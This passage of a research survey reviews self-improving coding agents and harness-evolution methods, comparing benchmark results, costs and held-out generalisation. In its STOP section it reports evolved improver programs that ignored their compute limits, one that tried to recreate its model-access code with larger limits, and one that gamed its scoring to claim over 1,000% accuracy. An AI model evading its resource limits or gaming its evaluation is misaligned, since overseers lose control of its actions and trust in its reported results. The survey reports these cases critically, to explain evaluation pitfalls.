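Beta( τ(1 + clade passes), τ(1 + clade failures) )

and edits the agent with the highest number. A Beta distribution describes which success rates are plausible given the passes and failures. It is wide when there are few tests, so a little-tested agent sometimes wins the draw. The factor τ starts at 1 and grows as the budget runs out, which narrows the distributions and makes the search less adventurous.

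Suppose there are two candidates, each with three working children:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own tests passed | 12 of 20 (60%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Descendants' tests passed | 18 of 60 (30%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |
| Clade total | 30 of 80 (37.5%) | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |

A system that always edits the best scorer would choose A. The DGM's formula gives A a weight of 0.183 and B a weight of 0.067, so the DGM would choose A 73% of the time. When τ is 1, the HGM draws from Beta(31, 51) for A and Beta(43, 39) for B. These distributions have means of 0.38 and 0.52 and standard deviations of about 0.05, so B's draw is higher and the HGM chooses B about 97% of the time. The choice is much less certain with less evidence. If A had passed 3 of 5 tests, B had passed 2 of 5, and neither had any descendants, the HGM would choose A 72% of the time and B 28%.

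The HGM also runs one test at a time instead of testing every child on a fixed set of tasks. It again uses Thompson sampling to pick the agent, but this time with each agent's own results. It creates a new agent only when N^0.6 is at least the number of existing agents, where N is the number of tests so far. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents, while testing each agent on 60 tasks would allow only 13.

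Wang and colleagues compared the three systems using the same seed agent, models and limit of 800 tests. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, two Qwen3-Coder models filled these roles.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | CPU-hours | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
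| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM solved about two more tasks than the DGM on each benchmark, a difference that could easily be luck. Its time savings are more convincing, although some of them come from running edits and tests in parallel without waiting for a whole batch to finish.

In a larger search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, the score with GPT-5 mini rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of 300 problems. On the 207 problems not used in the search, the score rose from 34.8% to 40.1%, a gain about two thirds as large.

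### Sharing discoveries between branches

In the DGM and the HGM, an agent inherits code only from its own ancestors. If one branch develops a good search tool and another develops a good way to run tests, no agent has both until one branch also develops what the other has. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting two parents learn from each other.

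The GEA system ranks agents by score × √novelty and takes the top two as parents. To measure novelty, it represents each agent by the list of tasks it solved and computes the average distance to the four agents with the most similar lists, so an agent that solves unusual tasks gets a bonus. GEA then collects each parent's past code edits, its attempt at one failed task, the full log of that attempt and the test result. Both parents receive the whole collection, and each edits its own code to produce a child. This lets a parent adopt an idea from the other branch without merging two programs.

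Weng and colleagues compared GEA with their own version of the DGM, generating the same number of agents with each. GEA reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, against 56.7% and 68.3% for the DGM. They also identified nine tools that drove the improvements on SWE-bench. GEA's best agent had eight of them and the DGM's best had five. The four missing from the DGM's best agent had appeared in other branches of the DGM's tree, but the system failed to combine them with the other five.

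GEA also repaired deliberately inserted bugs in 1.4 rounds on average, while the DGM took 5. But GEA's faulty agent had a partner without the bug, so it could consult a working example.

GEA's SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% to 71.0%, but the rise doesn't come from the harness alone, because Weng and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Sonnet 4.5 two thirds of the way through. The comparison with the DGM is fairer, because both systems switched models on the same schedule, but their final SWE-bench scores may come from different sets of tasks. Unless the scores are averages over several runs, the DGM's 56.7% is possible on 60 tasks (34 solved) but not on 500, and GEA's 71.0% is possible on 500 tasks (355 solved) but not on 60. Some edits may also suit these tasks in particular. One edit in the best agent, which added 10 points, was called "docutils_debug". Docutils is a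 text-processing library used by the Sphinx project, which supplies half of the 50 tasks in the main search set.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more evidence for sharing by adding two kinds of comparison to the HGM. Before an edit, the agent may compare its own attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another lineage. With 200 tests and the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the score on a 60-task Polyglot subset rose from 50.8% to 77.9% with the HGM and to 93.2% with both comparisons. Without the comparison between lineages, it reached only 74.6%. On SWE-bench, the score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with the HGM and to 78.3% with the new system, which solved three more tasks than the HGM. The size of the benefit is uncertain because Liu and colleagues had the budget for few repeated runs, but the large Polyglot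 gap fits the pattern in GEA.

### Cost and gain

The 2025 scores can still help to compare search methods, but they no longer indicate how well a good coding agent performs. When the DGM reached 50.0%, the best open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. A year later, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 68.3% on the 60-task subset before any evolution.

One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost $22,000, and GEA cost about $13,000. Testing accounted for most of GEA's cost, which is why it matters that the HGM drops weak agents early. Wang and colleagues spent about $5,000 on their experiments with all three systems, partly because they used cheaper models. The search in *Mendel Gödel Machine* ran for 96 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors and gained 10 points on SWE-bench, or six more tasks out of 60.

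An evolved harness can be reused, so an expensive search may pay off for someone with thousands of similar tasks. Whether it does also depends on the cost of running the agent. Zhang and colleagues note that the DGM's better agents cost more per task than the seed agent.

A simpler search might also find an equally good harness for the same money. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared elaborate evolutionary systems with two basic methods: asking a model for many independent programs, and asking for new programs in light of earlier ones. With equal budgets, at least one basic method matched or beat a specialised system in each of four areas, including the design of agent harnesses. The DGM's comparisons don't control for spending. On SWE-bench, the run without an archive and the run in which the seed agent made every edit each cost about $10,000, less than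 half the cost of the full system.

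## Can an agent get better at improving itself?

An agent's score can rise for many rounds under repeated improvement, in which a fixed procedure edits the agent again and again. Good's intelligence explosion depends on recursive improvement, in which the editing procedure also gets better, so that it achieves more than the original procedure would have from the same starting point.

The improver is the editing procedure, including the proposer's instructions and tools and the code that selects what the proposer reads. In some systems, people write the improver once and it stays fixed. In others, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent edits itself, so the improver can get better or worse.

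### What would count as evidence

If an improver adds 3 points in the first round and 6 in the fifth, it may have become more skilful, or the fifth-round agent may have been easier to improve. A better improver can also add fewer points. One that closes 20% of the gap to a perfect score adds 12 points to an agent that starts at 40%, while one that closes 30% of the gap adds only 3 points to an agent that starts at 90%.

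Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give an extreme example. Agents A and B both score zero, but any improver would add 10 points to A and 80 to B. If researchers see an early improver work only on A and a later one work only on B, the later one looks 70 points better, although the two are equally good. They also prove that more runs of this kind don't help if the agent's state always determines which improver works on it. Researchers have to try an improver on an agent it would not normally be used on.

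The swap test does this. Researchers give the old and new improvers identical copies of the same agent and the same budget, and then compare the agents they produce. Write G(I, H, B) for the average gain on held-out tasks when improver I starts from harness H with budget B. The new improver is better at H if

G(I_new, H, B) > G(I_old, H, B).

One such result shows that the improver got better, but not that it will keep getting better. Chen and colleagues would accept a claim of compounding only if repeated swap tests showed growing gains. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) also includes the cost of finding and testing the new improver in the budget for improvement. An improver that cost $10,000 to find and saves $100 per search would recover that cost after 100 searches.

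Few studies compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point and with the same budget. Among papers collected up to October 2026, Chen and colleagues found 26 that claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 made some related comparison, but only 4 made this one. A common alternative is to compare a full run in which the improver can change with one in which it stays frozen. That shows whether letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but it doesn't isolate the improver's skill, because the improvers in the two runs are soon working on different agents.

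### STOP, an improver that rewrites its own code

Programs that revise their own methods existed before language models. Ren and colleagues describe EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that stored its rules of thumb as code and could change and test them. Its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, were the first to build such a loop with a language model. Their improver is a short program that receives some code, a function that scores the code, and access to a model. It asks the model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is code too, it can also take itself as input:

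I(t) = I(t−1)( û, I(t−1), L )

Here L is the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and û is the function that scores improvers. It applies an improver to a set of tasks and averages the results:

û(I) = average of u( I(u, s, L) ) over the tasks

where s is the starting solution to a task and u is the task's own scoring function.

The main task was learning parity with noise. Each string of ten bits has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. With GPT-3.5, the average fell, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Some edits that were harmless in a short puzzle solution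 damaged the longer improver. Scores with Mixtral, an open-weight model, fell more slowly because most of its changes were small and harmless.

These models are now far out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence about which models can do this today. It does show that the same loop can help one model and harm another, because a faulty improver also has to write its own replacement.

GPT-4's rewrites included several standard search methods. In beam search, for example, the improver keeps the best few solutions and develops each one further. To see whether such changes were useful elsewhere, Zelikman and colleagues took an improver from the fourth round and tried it on five new tasks:

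| Task | Starting solution | After the seed improver | After the evolved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Max-cut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This comes close to a swap test, since both improvers start from the same solution. But it measures how well an improver improves puzzle solutions, which may not show how well it rewrites improvers. The evolved improver may also have used more of its allowed model calls. One improver shown in the paper, from a later round, keeps generating new solutions until it runs out of calls or stops making progress.

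Letting an improver rewrite itself also produced programs that ignored their computing limits or received invalid scores. When the researchers wrote a limit into the seed improver's prompt, later versions often left it out as a "simplification". When nothing enforced the limit, programs that ignored it scored better, so the loop selected them. The researchers then enforced the limits in the code that gave the improver access to the model, but at least one proposed program tried to create a new copy of that code with larger limits. Another program returned its predictions in an unexpected format and received an accuracy of over 1,000%. A higher score is therefore good evidence of a better improver only if the improver can't change how it is scored or how much computing it may use.

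### Hyperagents

The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine solves coding problems and edits its own code. The method relies on the overlap between these skills, since an agent that gets better at the first may get better at the second. Judging research papers has no such overlap with editing code, so *Hyperagents* splits the agent into a task agent and a meta agent that edits the code. Both are part of one program, and the meta agent can edit any of it, including its own instructions.

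The seed agents are simple. The task agent makes a single call to the model. The meta agent can run commands and edit files, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. It is also told where to find earlier results and how many rounds are left. The model's weights, the tests, the overall budget and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

In the main experiment, each system worked on two tasks for 100 rounds. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a paper. In the other, it wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers ran each method five times and tested the best agents on separate tasks. The median scores were:

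| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Frozen meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Editable meta agent, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The system with an editable meta agent did significantly better on both tasks than the one with a frozen meta agent, but the frozen version was easy to beat. The seed task agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and in most runs the system with the frozen meta agent was still at or near zero after 100 rounds. The editable system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant. On the Polyglot programming exercises, the editable system's score rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, about the same gain as the original Darwin Gödel Machine. Making the whole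 improver editable removed the need to adapt the system by hand, but the final agents were not clearly better than the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

The researchers then measured the skill of the meta agent directly. They froze it, let it produce up to *k* new task agents, and calculated

imp@k = score of the best new task agent − score of the starting task agent.

They chose the best agent on validation tasks and scored it on separate test tasks. The new task was to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, which none of the evolved agents had done before. To find out which half of the program mattered, they transferred the evolved task agent and meta agent separately:

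| Evolved parts transferred | Median imp@50 | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

The first and third rows are essentially a swap test. The seed and evolved meta agents start from the same task agent and each get 50 rounds, although they may use different amounts of computation per round. The worst run with an evolved meta agent gained 0.55, while the best run with the seed meta agent gained 0.13. This is strong evidence that the evolved meta agents are better at improving the task agent.

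Some of the evolved meta agents had added code to record scores across rounds, and a memory for explanations and plans. One agent noted that version 55 was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine their strengths. These practices could help with almost any task. However, grading partly resembles paper review. In both, the agent reads a long document and returns one of a few labels, and the seed agent scored zero because of its output format. A meta agent that had learned to fix the format would have had a large advantage, so the transfer may be less general than the change of subject suggests.

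The results show no sign that a better improver led to accelerating gains. When the researchers let the meta agents keep changing and ran the system for 200 rounds on mathematics grading, it reached 0.640 starting from the evolved agents and 0.610 starting from the seed agents. The difference was not statistically significant, so most of the head start had disappeared. The frozen evolved meta agents had already reached 0.630 after 50 rounds, though the two experiments differ in other ways.

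A human-written grader scored 0.670 on the same tasks. Starting from that grader, an evolved meta agent raised the score to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. *Hyperagents* presents accelerating improvement as a long-term goal, and these experiments don't establish that it happens.

### Recursive Harness Self-Improvement

A method's name does not always show which kind of improvement it performs. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method (RHI) that writes a separate harness for each task. The harness is a text that specifies how a coding agent should divide the work among several roles, what each role must report, and in what order to proceed.

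In each round, the agent does the task from the beginning with the current harness. A language model, the judge, compares the result with the previous round's and picks the better one or declares a tie. Another model, the optimizer, then rewrites the harness using the record of all verdicts so far. The optimizer has more evidence in later rounds, but its instructions, the base model and the judge stay fixed. RHI is repeated improvement in the sense used here because nothing makes the optimizer itself better.

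The experiments used 30 machine-learning research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, which a language model wrote from job advertisements. They mainly compared an agent with an evolved harness to the same model at a higher reasoning setting without one. After two rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the harness at "high" beat Sonnet 4.6 without it at "max" in 20 of 30 comparisons. With only 30 tasks, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 50% to 84%, so this result alone could be luck, though that is unlikely. Claude Opus 4.7 needed one round to beat its higher settings and Opus 4.8 needed two, which makes luck less likely to explain the overall pattern.

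The gains came early and then levelled off. In a separate comparison with the stronger Opus 4.7, Sonnet's results improved substantially at first and reached a plateau between the second and fourth rounds. The harness text also changed less and less. The researchers measured the similarity of successive versions on a scale where 1 means the same direction in a numerical representation of meaning:

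| Revision | Similarity to the previous version |
|---|---|
| Seed to round 1 | 0.82 |
| Round 1 to round 2 | 0.97 |
| Round 2 to round 3 | 0.98 |
| Round 3 to round 4 | 0.99 |

The first revision adapts a general plan to a particular task, and later ones mostly refine it. This fits the results, but it doesn't prove that later edits were useless, because a small change in wording can have a large effect.

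Sonnet's final run, with the second-round harness, cost 2.38 times as much as the plain "high" setting, compared with 2.56 times for "max". The 2.38 figure excludes the two earlier runs, one with the seed harness and one after the first revision. Someone who needs to do the task only once has to pay for all three runs.

### When agents help build the next model

STOP, Hyperagents and RHI all keep the base model fixed. In a larger loop, agents help researchers build the next base model, which then powers better agents. This loop does not require any single program to rewrite itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes it as one that people, agents, automatic tests and computing hardware can form together, provided that the gains from one cycle help produce more in the next. Greater use of AI is not enough to show that gains are building on each other in this way.

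In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings by its own models. In an October securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, the company said that the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

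Neither number measures how fast the research advances. Suppose the work that Claude now leads used to take 26% of a project's time and now takes none. If nothing else changed, the project would finish in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller if people spend time checking the work, or larger if Claude also speeds up the other 74%. Producing 45 times as much code also doesn't mean 45 times as much progress, since much of the work may depend on experiments that take as long as before.

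Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its rate of progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, however, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

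A steady trend is evidence against a large acceleration so far, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference. Improvements may be getting harder to find, in which case progress would have slowed without AI's help. More computing power could also hide a change in research productivity. The improver and the thing it improves change together, which is the same difficulty the swap test addresses in small experiments. A comparable test for a laboratory would give similar research teams the same starting model and computing budget, but give some an older AI assistant and others a newer one.

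## Do the revisions help on tasks the agent has not seen?

Most of the scores so far come from the tasks that guided the revisions, so they can be misleading in two ways. The system may have kept a harness because of a lucky score. Or the harness's edits may help on those tasks but not on others, as when a prompt describes the layout of one particular project. Rerunning the same tasks will show whether a score was lucky, but finding edits that are too specific requires new tasks.

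### Luck in picking the best version

Suppose a system tests K candidate harnesses and keeps the one with the highest score. The measured score of candidate *k* is X_k = μ_k + ε_k, where μ_k is its true average score on these tasks and ε_k is the error due to luck. This error averages zero for any one candidate, but lucky candidates are more likely to be kept, so the measured score of the kept candidate is too high on average. This excess is called selection optimism.

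Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, use a standard bound on its size. Let *s* be the spread of the luck, which is its standard deviation if luck follows a normal distribution. The winner's luck cannot exceed the largest luck among all K candidates, and for any positive number λ,

exp(λ E[max ε]) ≤ E[exp(λ max ε)] ≤ Σ E[exp(λ ε_k)] ≤ K exp(λ²s²/2)

The first step holds because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The next replaces the largest of K positive terms with their sum, and the last is a property of normal (and many other) distributions. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

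E[max ε] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λs²/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 ln K)/s, so

selection optimism ≤ s√(2 ln K)

Tian and colleagues used DeepPlanning, a benchmark of travel-planning tasks in which a program scores each plan from 0 to 1. On their 48 search tasks, the score from a single run had a standard deviation of about 0.023, and their longest search tested 26 candidates. The bound is then 0.023 × √(2 ln 26) ≈ 0.059. If all 26 candidates were equally good and the noise were normally distributed, the winner's score would be about 0.046 too high on average, which could be mistaken for improvement.

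The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates, K, rising only to 0.065 when K doubles to 52. Averaging four runs per candidate halves *s* and lowers the bound to 0.029. Tian and colleagues did this, and they also measured each winner again before the next round so that a lucky score would not carry forward.

Repeated runs do not guard against edits that help only on the search tasks. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) therefore sets aside tasks that the search never uses and that researchers use only once, for the final report. The held-out tasks in Self-Harness did not meet this standard. Even tasks kept out of the search may share quirks with the search tasks if both come from the same benchmark, so *Bad Genius* (2026) tests harnesses on altered versions of the benchmark.

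### A controlled test on ARC-AGI-3

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) ran one of the most thorough tests so far in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*. They gave each model the rules and interface of ARC-AGI-3 but no harness, the program a model uses to play the games. The model wrote a complete harness using a fixed coding tool called OpenCode, then played five development games with it. It then received the harness's code, run records, scores and costs, and could rewrite any of the code or leave it alone. Each model had two rounds of revision, with no human edits or advice.

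Twenty other games provided no feedback at any stage. The researchers ran every version on them, including versions that had done badly on the development games. They tested seven models at the "high" reasoning setting and two of these again at "xhigh", with three independent lineages for each of the nine conditions. That makes 27 lineages, 81 versions of the harness and 2,025 game runs. The average RHAE scores were:

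| Version | Development games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 26.13 | 24.54 |
| After revision 1 | 31.59 | 25.87 |
| After revision 2 | 34.55 | 27.34 |

The development score rose by 8.42 points and the held-out score by 2.80. Lehmann and Vahdati call the difference the adaptation gap:

G = [S_dev(H₂) − S_dev(H₀)] − [S_held(H₂) − S_held(H₀)] = 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62

where H₀ is the initial harness and H₂ is the harness after both revisions. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.78 to 9.77. Selection optimism can't explain it, because the study always used the second revision as the final version, whatever its score. The likeliest explanation is that the models fitted their revisions to the five games they could see.

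The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. All the lineages used the same five development games, which may have been easier to improve on. Leaving one of them out of the average shrinks the gap to 3.02 points. Excluding games with certain interrupted or restarted runs gives a gap of 4.21 points, with an interval that just includes zero.

The held-out gain has an interval from −1.44 to 7.35 points, so the revisions may have had no average benefit or a fairly useful one. With 27 lineages, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a gain of 3 points would take about 126 lineages, which would cost $85,000 at the study's prices. There was room for improvement, since people have built harnesses with which Claude Opus 5 scores 100 on all these games.

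The held-out averages for each condition were:

| Model and setting | Initial harness | After revision 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 82.9 | 94.4 | +11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 42.0 | 41.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 31.3 | 40.0 | +8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 | +3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1 | 23.8 | +2.7 |
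| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2 | 0.7 | −3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |

Each row averages only three lineages, whose results often conflicted. Across the study, 15 lineages improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse. Nine gained more than 5 points and three lost more than 5.

GPT-5.6 Sol at "high" produced one of the largest gains and one of the largest losses. In one lineage, the held-out score rose from 20.38 to 29.24 and then to 53.56. Before the second revision, three development games had ended because the harness reached its limit of 100 decisions. The model raised the limit to 120 and improved the harness's memory of completed levels and its descriptions of objects and animations. The cost per game stayed at about $8. In another lineage, the score fell from 27.92 to 6.82 and then recovered only to 12.74.

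Lehmann and Vahdati checked how much of this was luck. Ten runs of the improved harness on the held-out games scored between 43.38 and 55.37, so 53.56 was toward the high end but far from the starting score. They also ran the first and last versions of both lineages three more times. The average change was +30.82 points in the first lineage (interval 9.97 to 51.67) and −16.57 points in the second (−28.16 to −4.99). Neither interval includes zero, so the gain and the loss were both real, even though the same model made the revisions in both lineages under the same instructions.

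In another loss, Sol at "xhigh" made its harness cheaper but worse. It stopped carrying its earlier replies from one call to the next and instead used separate calls and a short notebook, among other changes. Over the two revisions, the cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, and the held-out score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. The changes were not tested separately, so it is unclear which of them lowered the score.

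### Writing a revision and deciding to use it

The models could have kept the old harness, but they never did. Each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code, and the median was 449. Each time, the model looked at evidence from particular games, edited something relevant to it and produced a harness that passed the basic checks. The models took these sensible steps even in the revisions that did harm.

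A simple rule would have avoided many of the losses. For each lineage, Lehmann and Vahdati picked the version with the highest development score:

| Version used | Held-out score | Gain | Lineages worse than at the start | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the initial harness | 24.54 | – | – | $10.30 |
| Always revision 2 | 27.34 | +2.80 | 12 | $7.57 |
| Highest development score | 29.06 | +4.53 | 5 | $9.15 |
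| Best held-out score, known only in hindsight | 30.66 | +6.13 | 0 | $9.80 |

The interval for the 4.53-point gain is 0.81 to 8.68, which excludes zero. The rule selected the initial harness in nine lineages, the first revision in six and the second in twelve. A development score can therefore exaggerate an improvement and still help choose between versions.

The researchers thought of this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs a test on new lineages. Its 1.72-point advantage over always using the second revision is less secure than its advantage over the initial harness. When they chose versions with one development game left out, the advantage over the second revision fell to between 1.15 and 1.36 points, and the interval included zero in four of the five cases.

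### When one model plays through another's harness

In the main study, the model that built a harness also played through it, so a low score could come from bad engineering or bad play. To separate the two, Lehmann and Vahdati gave some finished harnesses to a different player. With Sol's harnesses, Terra and Luna scored 19 to 26 points less than Sol did, and only 1 to 6 points more than with their own harnesses. This suggests that their play was the main limit on their scores.

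For Sonnet, by contrast, the harness was the main limit. When Sol played through Sonnet's harnesses, the score rose by only 1 or 2 points, while Sol's own harnesses scored about 25 points higher. The researchers didn't test Sonnet with Sol's harnesses, or Sol with those of Terra and Luna, so they can't say whether Sonnet was also weak at playing, or Terra and Luna at writing harnesses.

The effect of a revision also depended on which model was playing. Sol's two revisions had changed its own scores by +33.18, −15.18 and −10.70 points in the three lineages. When the weaker models, Terra and Luna, played through the same harnesses, every change was between −5.51 and +8.20 points, so they gained much less than Sol from the best revision and lost less from the worst.

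### RRSI: restraining the search

In machine learning, regularisation means limiting a system so that it does not fit its training data too closely. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to harness evolution. Its system can edit any part of the harness but restricts how many edits the proposer may combine and which results justify keeping them. (This is a different group from the one that developed Live-SWE-agent.)

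The number of edits allowed in one candidate shrinks over the search. In round *t* of T, the budget is

b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

as a whole number. For coding, the budget starts at four edits and falls to one over 20 rounds. Early candidates can combine several changes that work only together, while later ones make it clear which edit changed the score. The proposer also sees a record of every edit that the system has tested, including the failures.

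Before any test, a critic (another run of the model) reads the changed code and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details of the benchmark. This check comes first because such an edit could otherwise earn a high score and then influence later rounds.

RRSI first runs the unchanged harness several times to estimate how much its score varies by chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it treats differences of up to 3 passes in 178 attempts as noise. It rejects any candidate that scores more than 3 passes below the best so far. A candidate that gains more than 3 passes may use up to 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each pass gained. One early candidate gained seven passes and used 130% more tokens, within its limit of 185%. A similar one gained three passes and used 26% more tokens, but RRSI rejected it because the gain could have been chance.

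Finally, a pruner checks which types of component have been useful. For example, if no edit to the memory has raised the score in the last four or five rounds, the system instructs the proposer to remove what it added to the memory.

Xia and colleagues ran the search separately for coding, office work and engineering design, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both solver and proposer. They then ran each final harness unchanged on other benchmarks:

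| Area | Benchmark | Role | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Search | 6.0 (4.3 to 9.3) |
| Coding | SWE-bench Verified | Other benchmark | 1.8 (1.1 to 4.0) |
| Office work | Harvey LAB, 120 legal tasks | Search | 1.1 (0.8 to 2.1) |
| Office work | Harvey LAB, 40 other tasks | Held-out | 2.3 (0.9 to 3.8) |
| Office work | JobBench | Other benchmark | 4.7 (2.9 to 7.4) |
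| Office work | GDPval | Other benchmark | 3.5 (1.8 to 6.9) |
| Office work | APEX-Agents | Other benchmark | 3.7 (1.4 to 7.5) |
| Engineering | EngDesign | Search | 4.9 (1.8 to 9.8) |
| Engineering | Frontier-Eng | Other benchmark | 4.3 (1.1 to 12.1) |

The paper's abstract gives 4.3 points as the largest gain on another benchmark, but the gain on JobBench was 4.7. A second run of all three searches produced similar gains on every benchmark.

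Raw gains in office work are hard to compare. They were larger on the other benchmarks than on the search tasks, but the seed harness already scored 89.4% on the Harvey LAB search tasks, which left little room to improve. As a share of the points still available, the gains were about 23% on the search tasks and 10% on the other benchmarks in coding, 10% and 7% in office work, and 10% and 5% in engineering. By this measure, roughly half of the improvement carried over.

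Xia and colleagues also ran four existing methods from the same seed, with the same model and number of candidates. They included Meta-Harness, AHE and two newer systems, TTHE and HarnessX. The results for office work were:

| Method | Search tasks | Held-out tasks, same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
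| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI without its restraints | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All the methods raised scores on held-out tasks from the same benchmark by about 2 points, but only RRSI did much better than the seed on the other benchmarks. Held-out tasks are therefore a weak test of generality when they come from the same benchmark as the search tasks.

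The final harnesses suggest a reason. Meta-Harness added 730 words of instructions that largely restated how Harvey LAB grades its tasks. TTHE added about 8,500 words, including two long blocks that apply only to documents with tracked changes. Neither set of additions named a particular task. RRSI tested 32 candidates and kept four edits. One made the agent check its coverage before finishing. The other three were small scripts that checked the finished file and reported omissions, such as a source figure that appeared in none of the agent's files.

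The comparison has some weaknesses. RRSI's developers ran the rival methods themselves, and AHE was designed for coding. RRSI's harness also used 55% more tokens per task than the seed, so extra computation may account for part of its gain. But the version without restraints used even more tokens and gained much less on the other benchmarks, so computation alone can't explain RRSI's lead.

### Two wider tests

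*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) is an environment that tests each version of an agent on several separate groups of tasks. The agents learned from Terminal-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of difficult academic questions. Two of the methods, AHE and TF-GRPO, each gained 17.1 points on the validation tasks used to choose a version. On new tasks from the same sources, AHE gained 9.1 points and TF-GRPO 3.6. On HLE questions from other subjects, AHE gained 6.3 points and TF-GRPO lost 2.5. Each of these last four changes amounts to five tasks or fewer, so luck could explain much of the difference.

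SEAGym reports more striking failures. When AHE revised its harness after every 10 tasks, it completed 39 of 40 updates, but its success rate on new tasks fell from 38.2% to 23.6%. When it learned only from HLE, one intermediate version gained 7.3 points on new tasks, but the final version scored zero. In a run with both sources, an edit broke the code that builds messages to the model, and the agent solved only 6 of its 80 training tasks before the last round repaired the fault. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the wider range of failures helped the agent recover, but they compared only one run of each kind.

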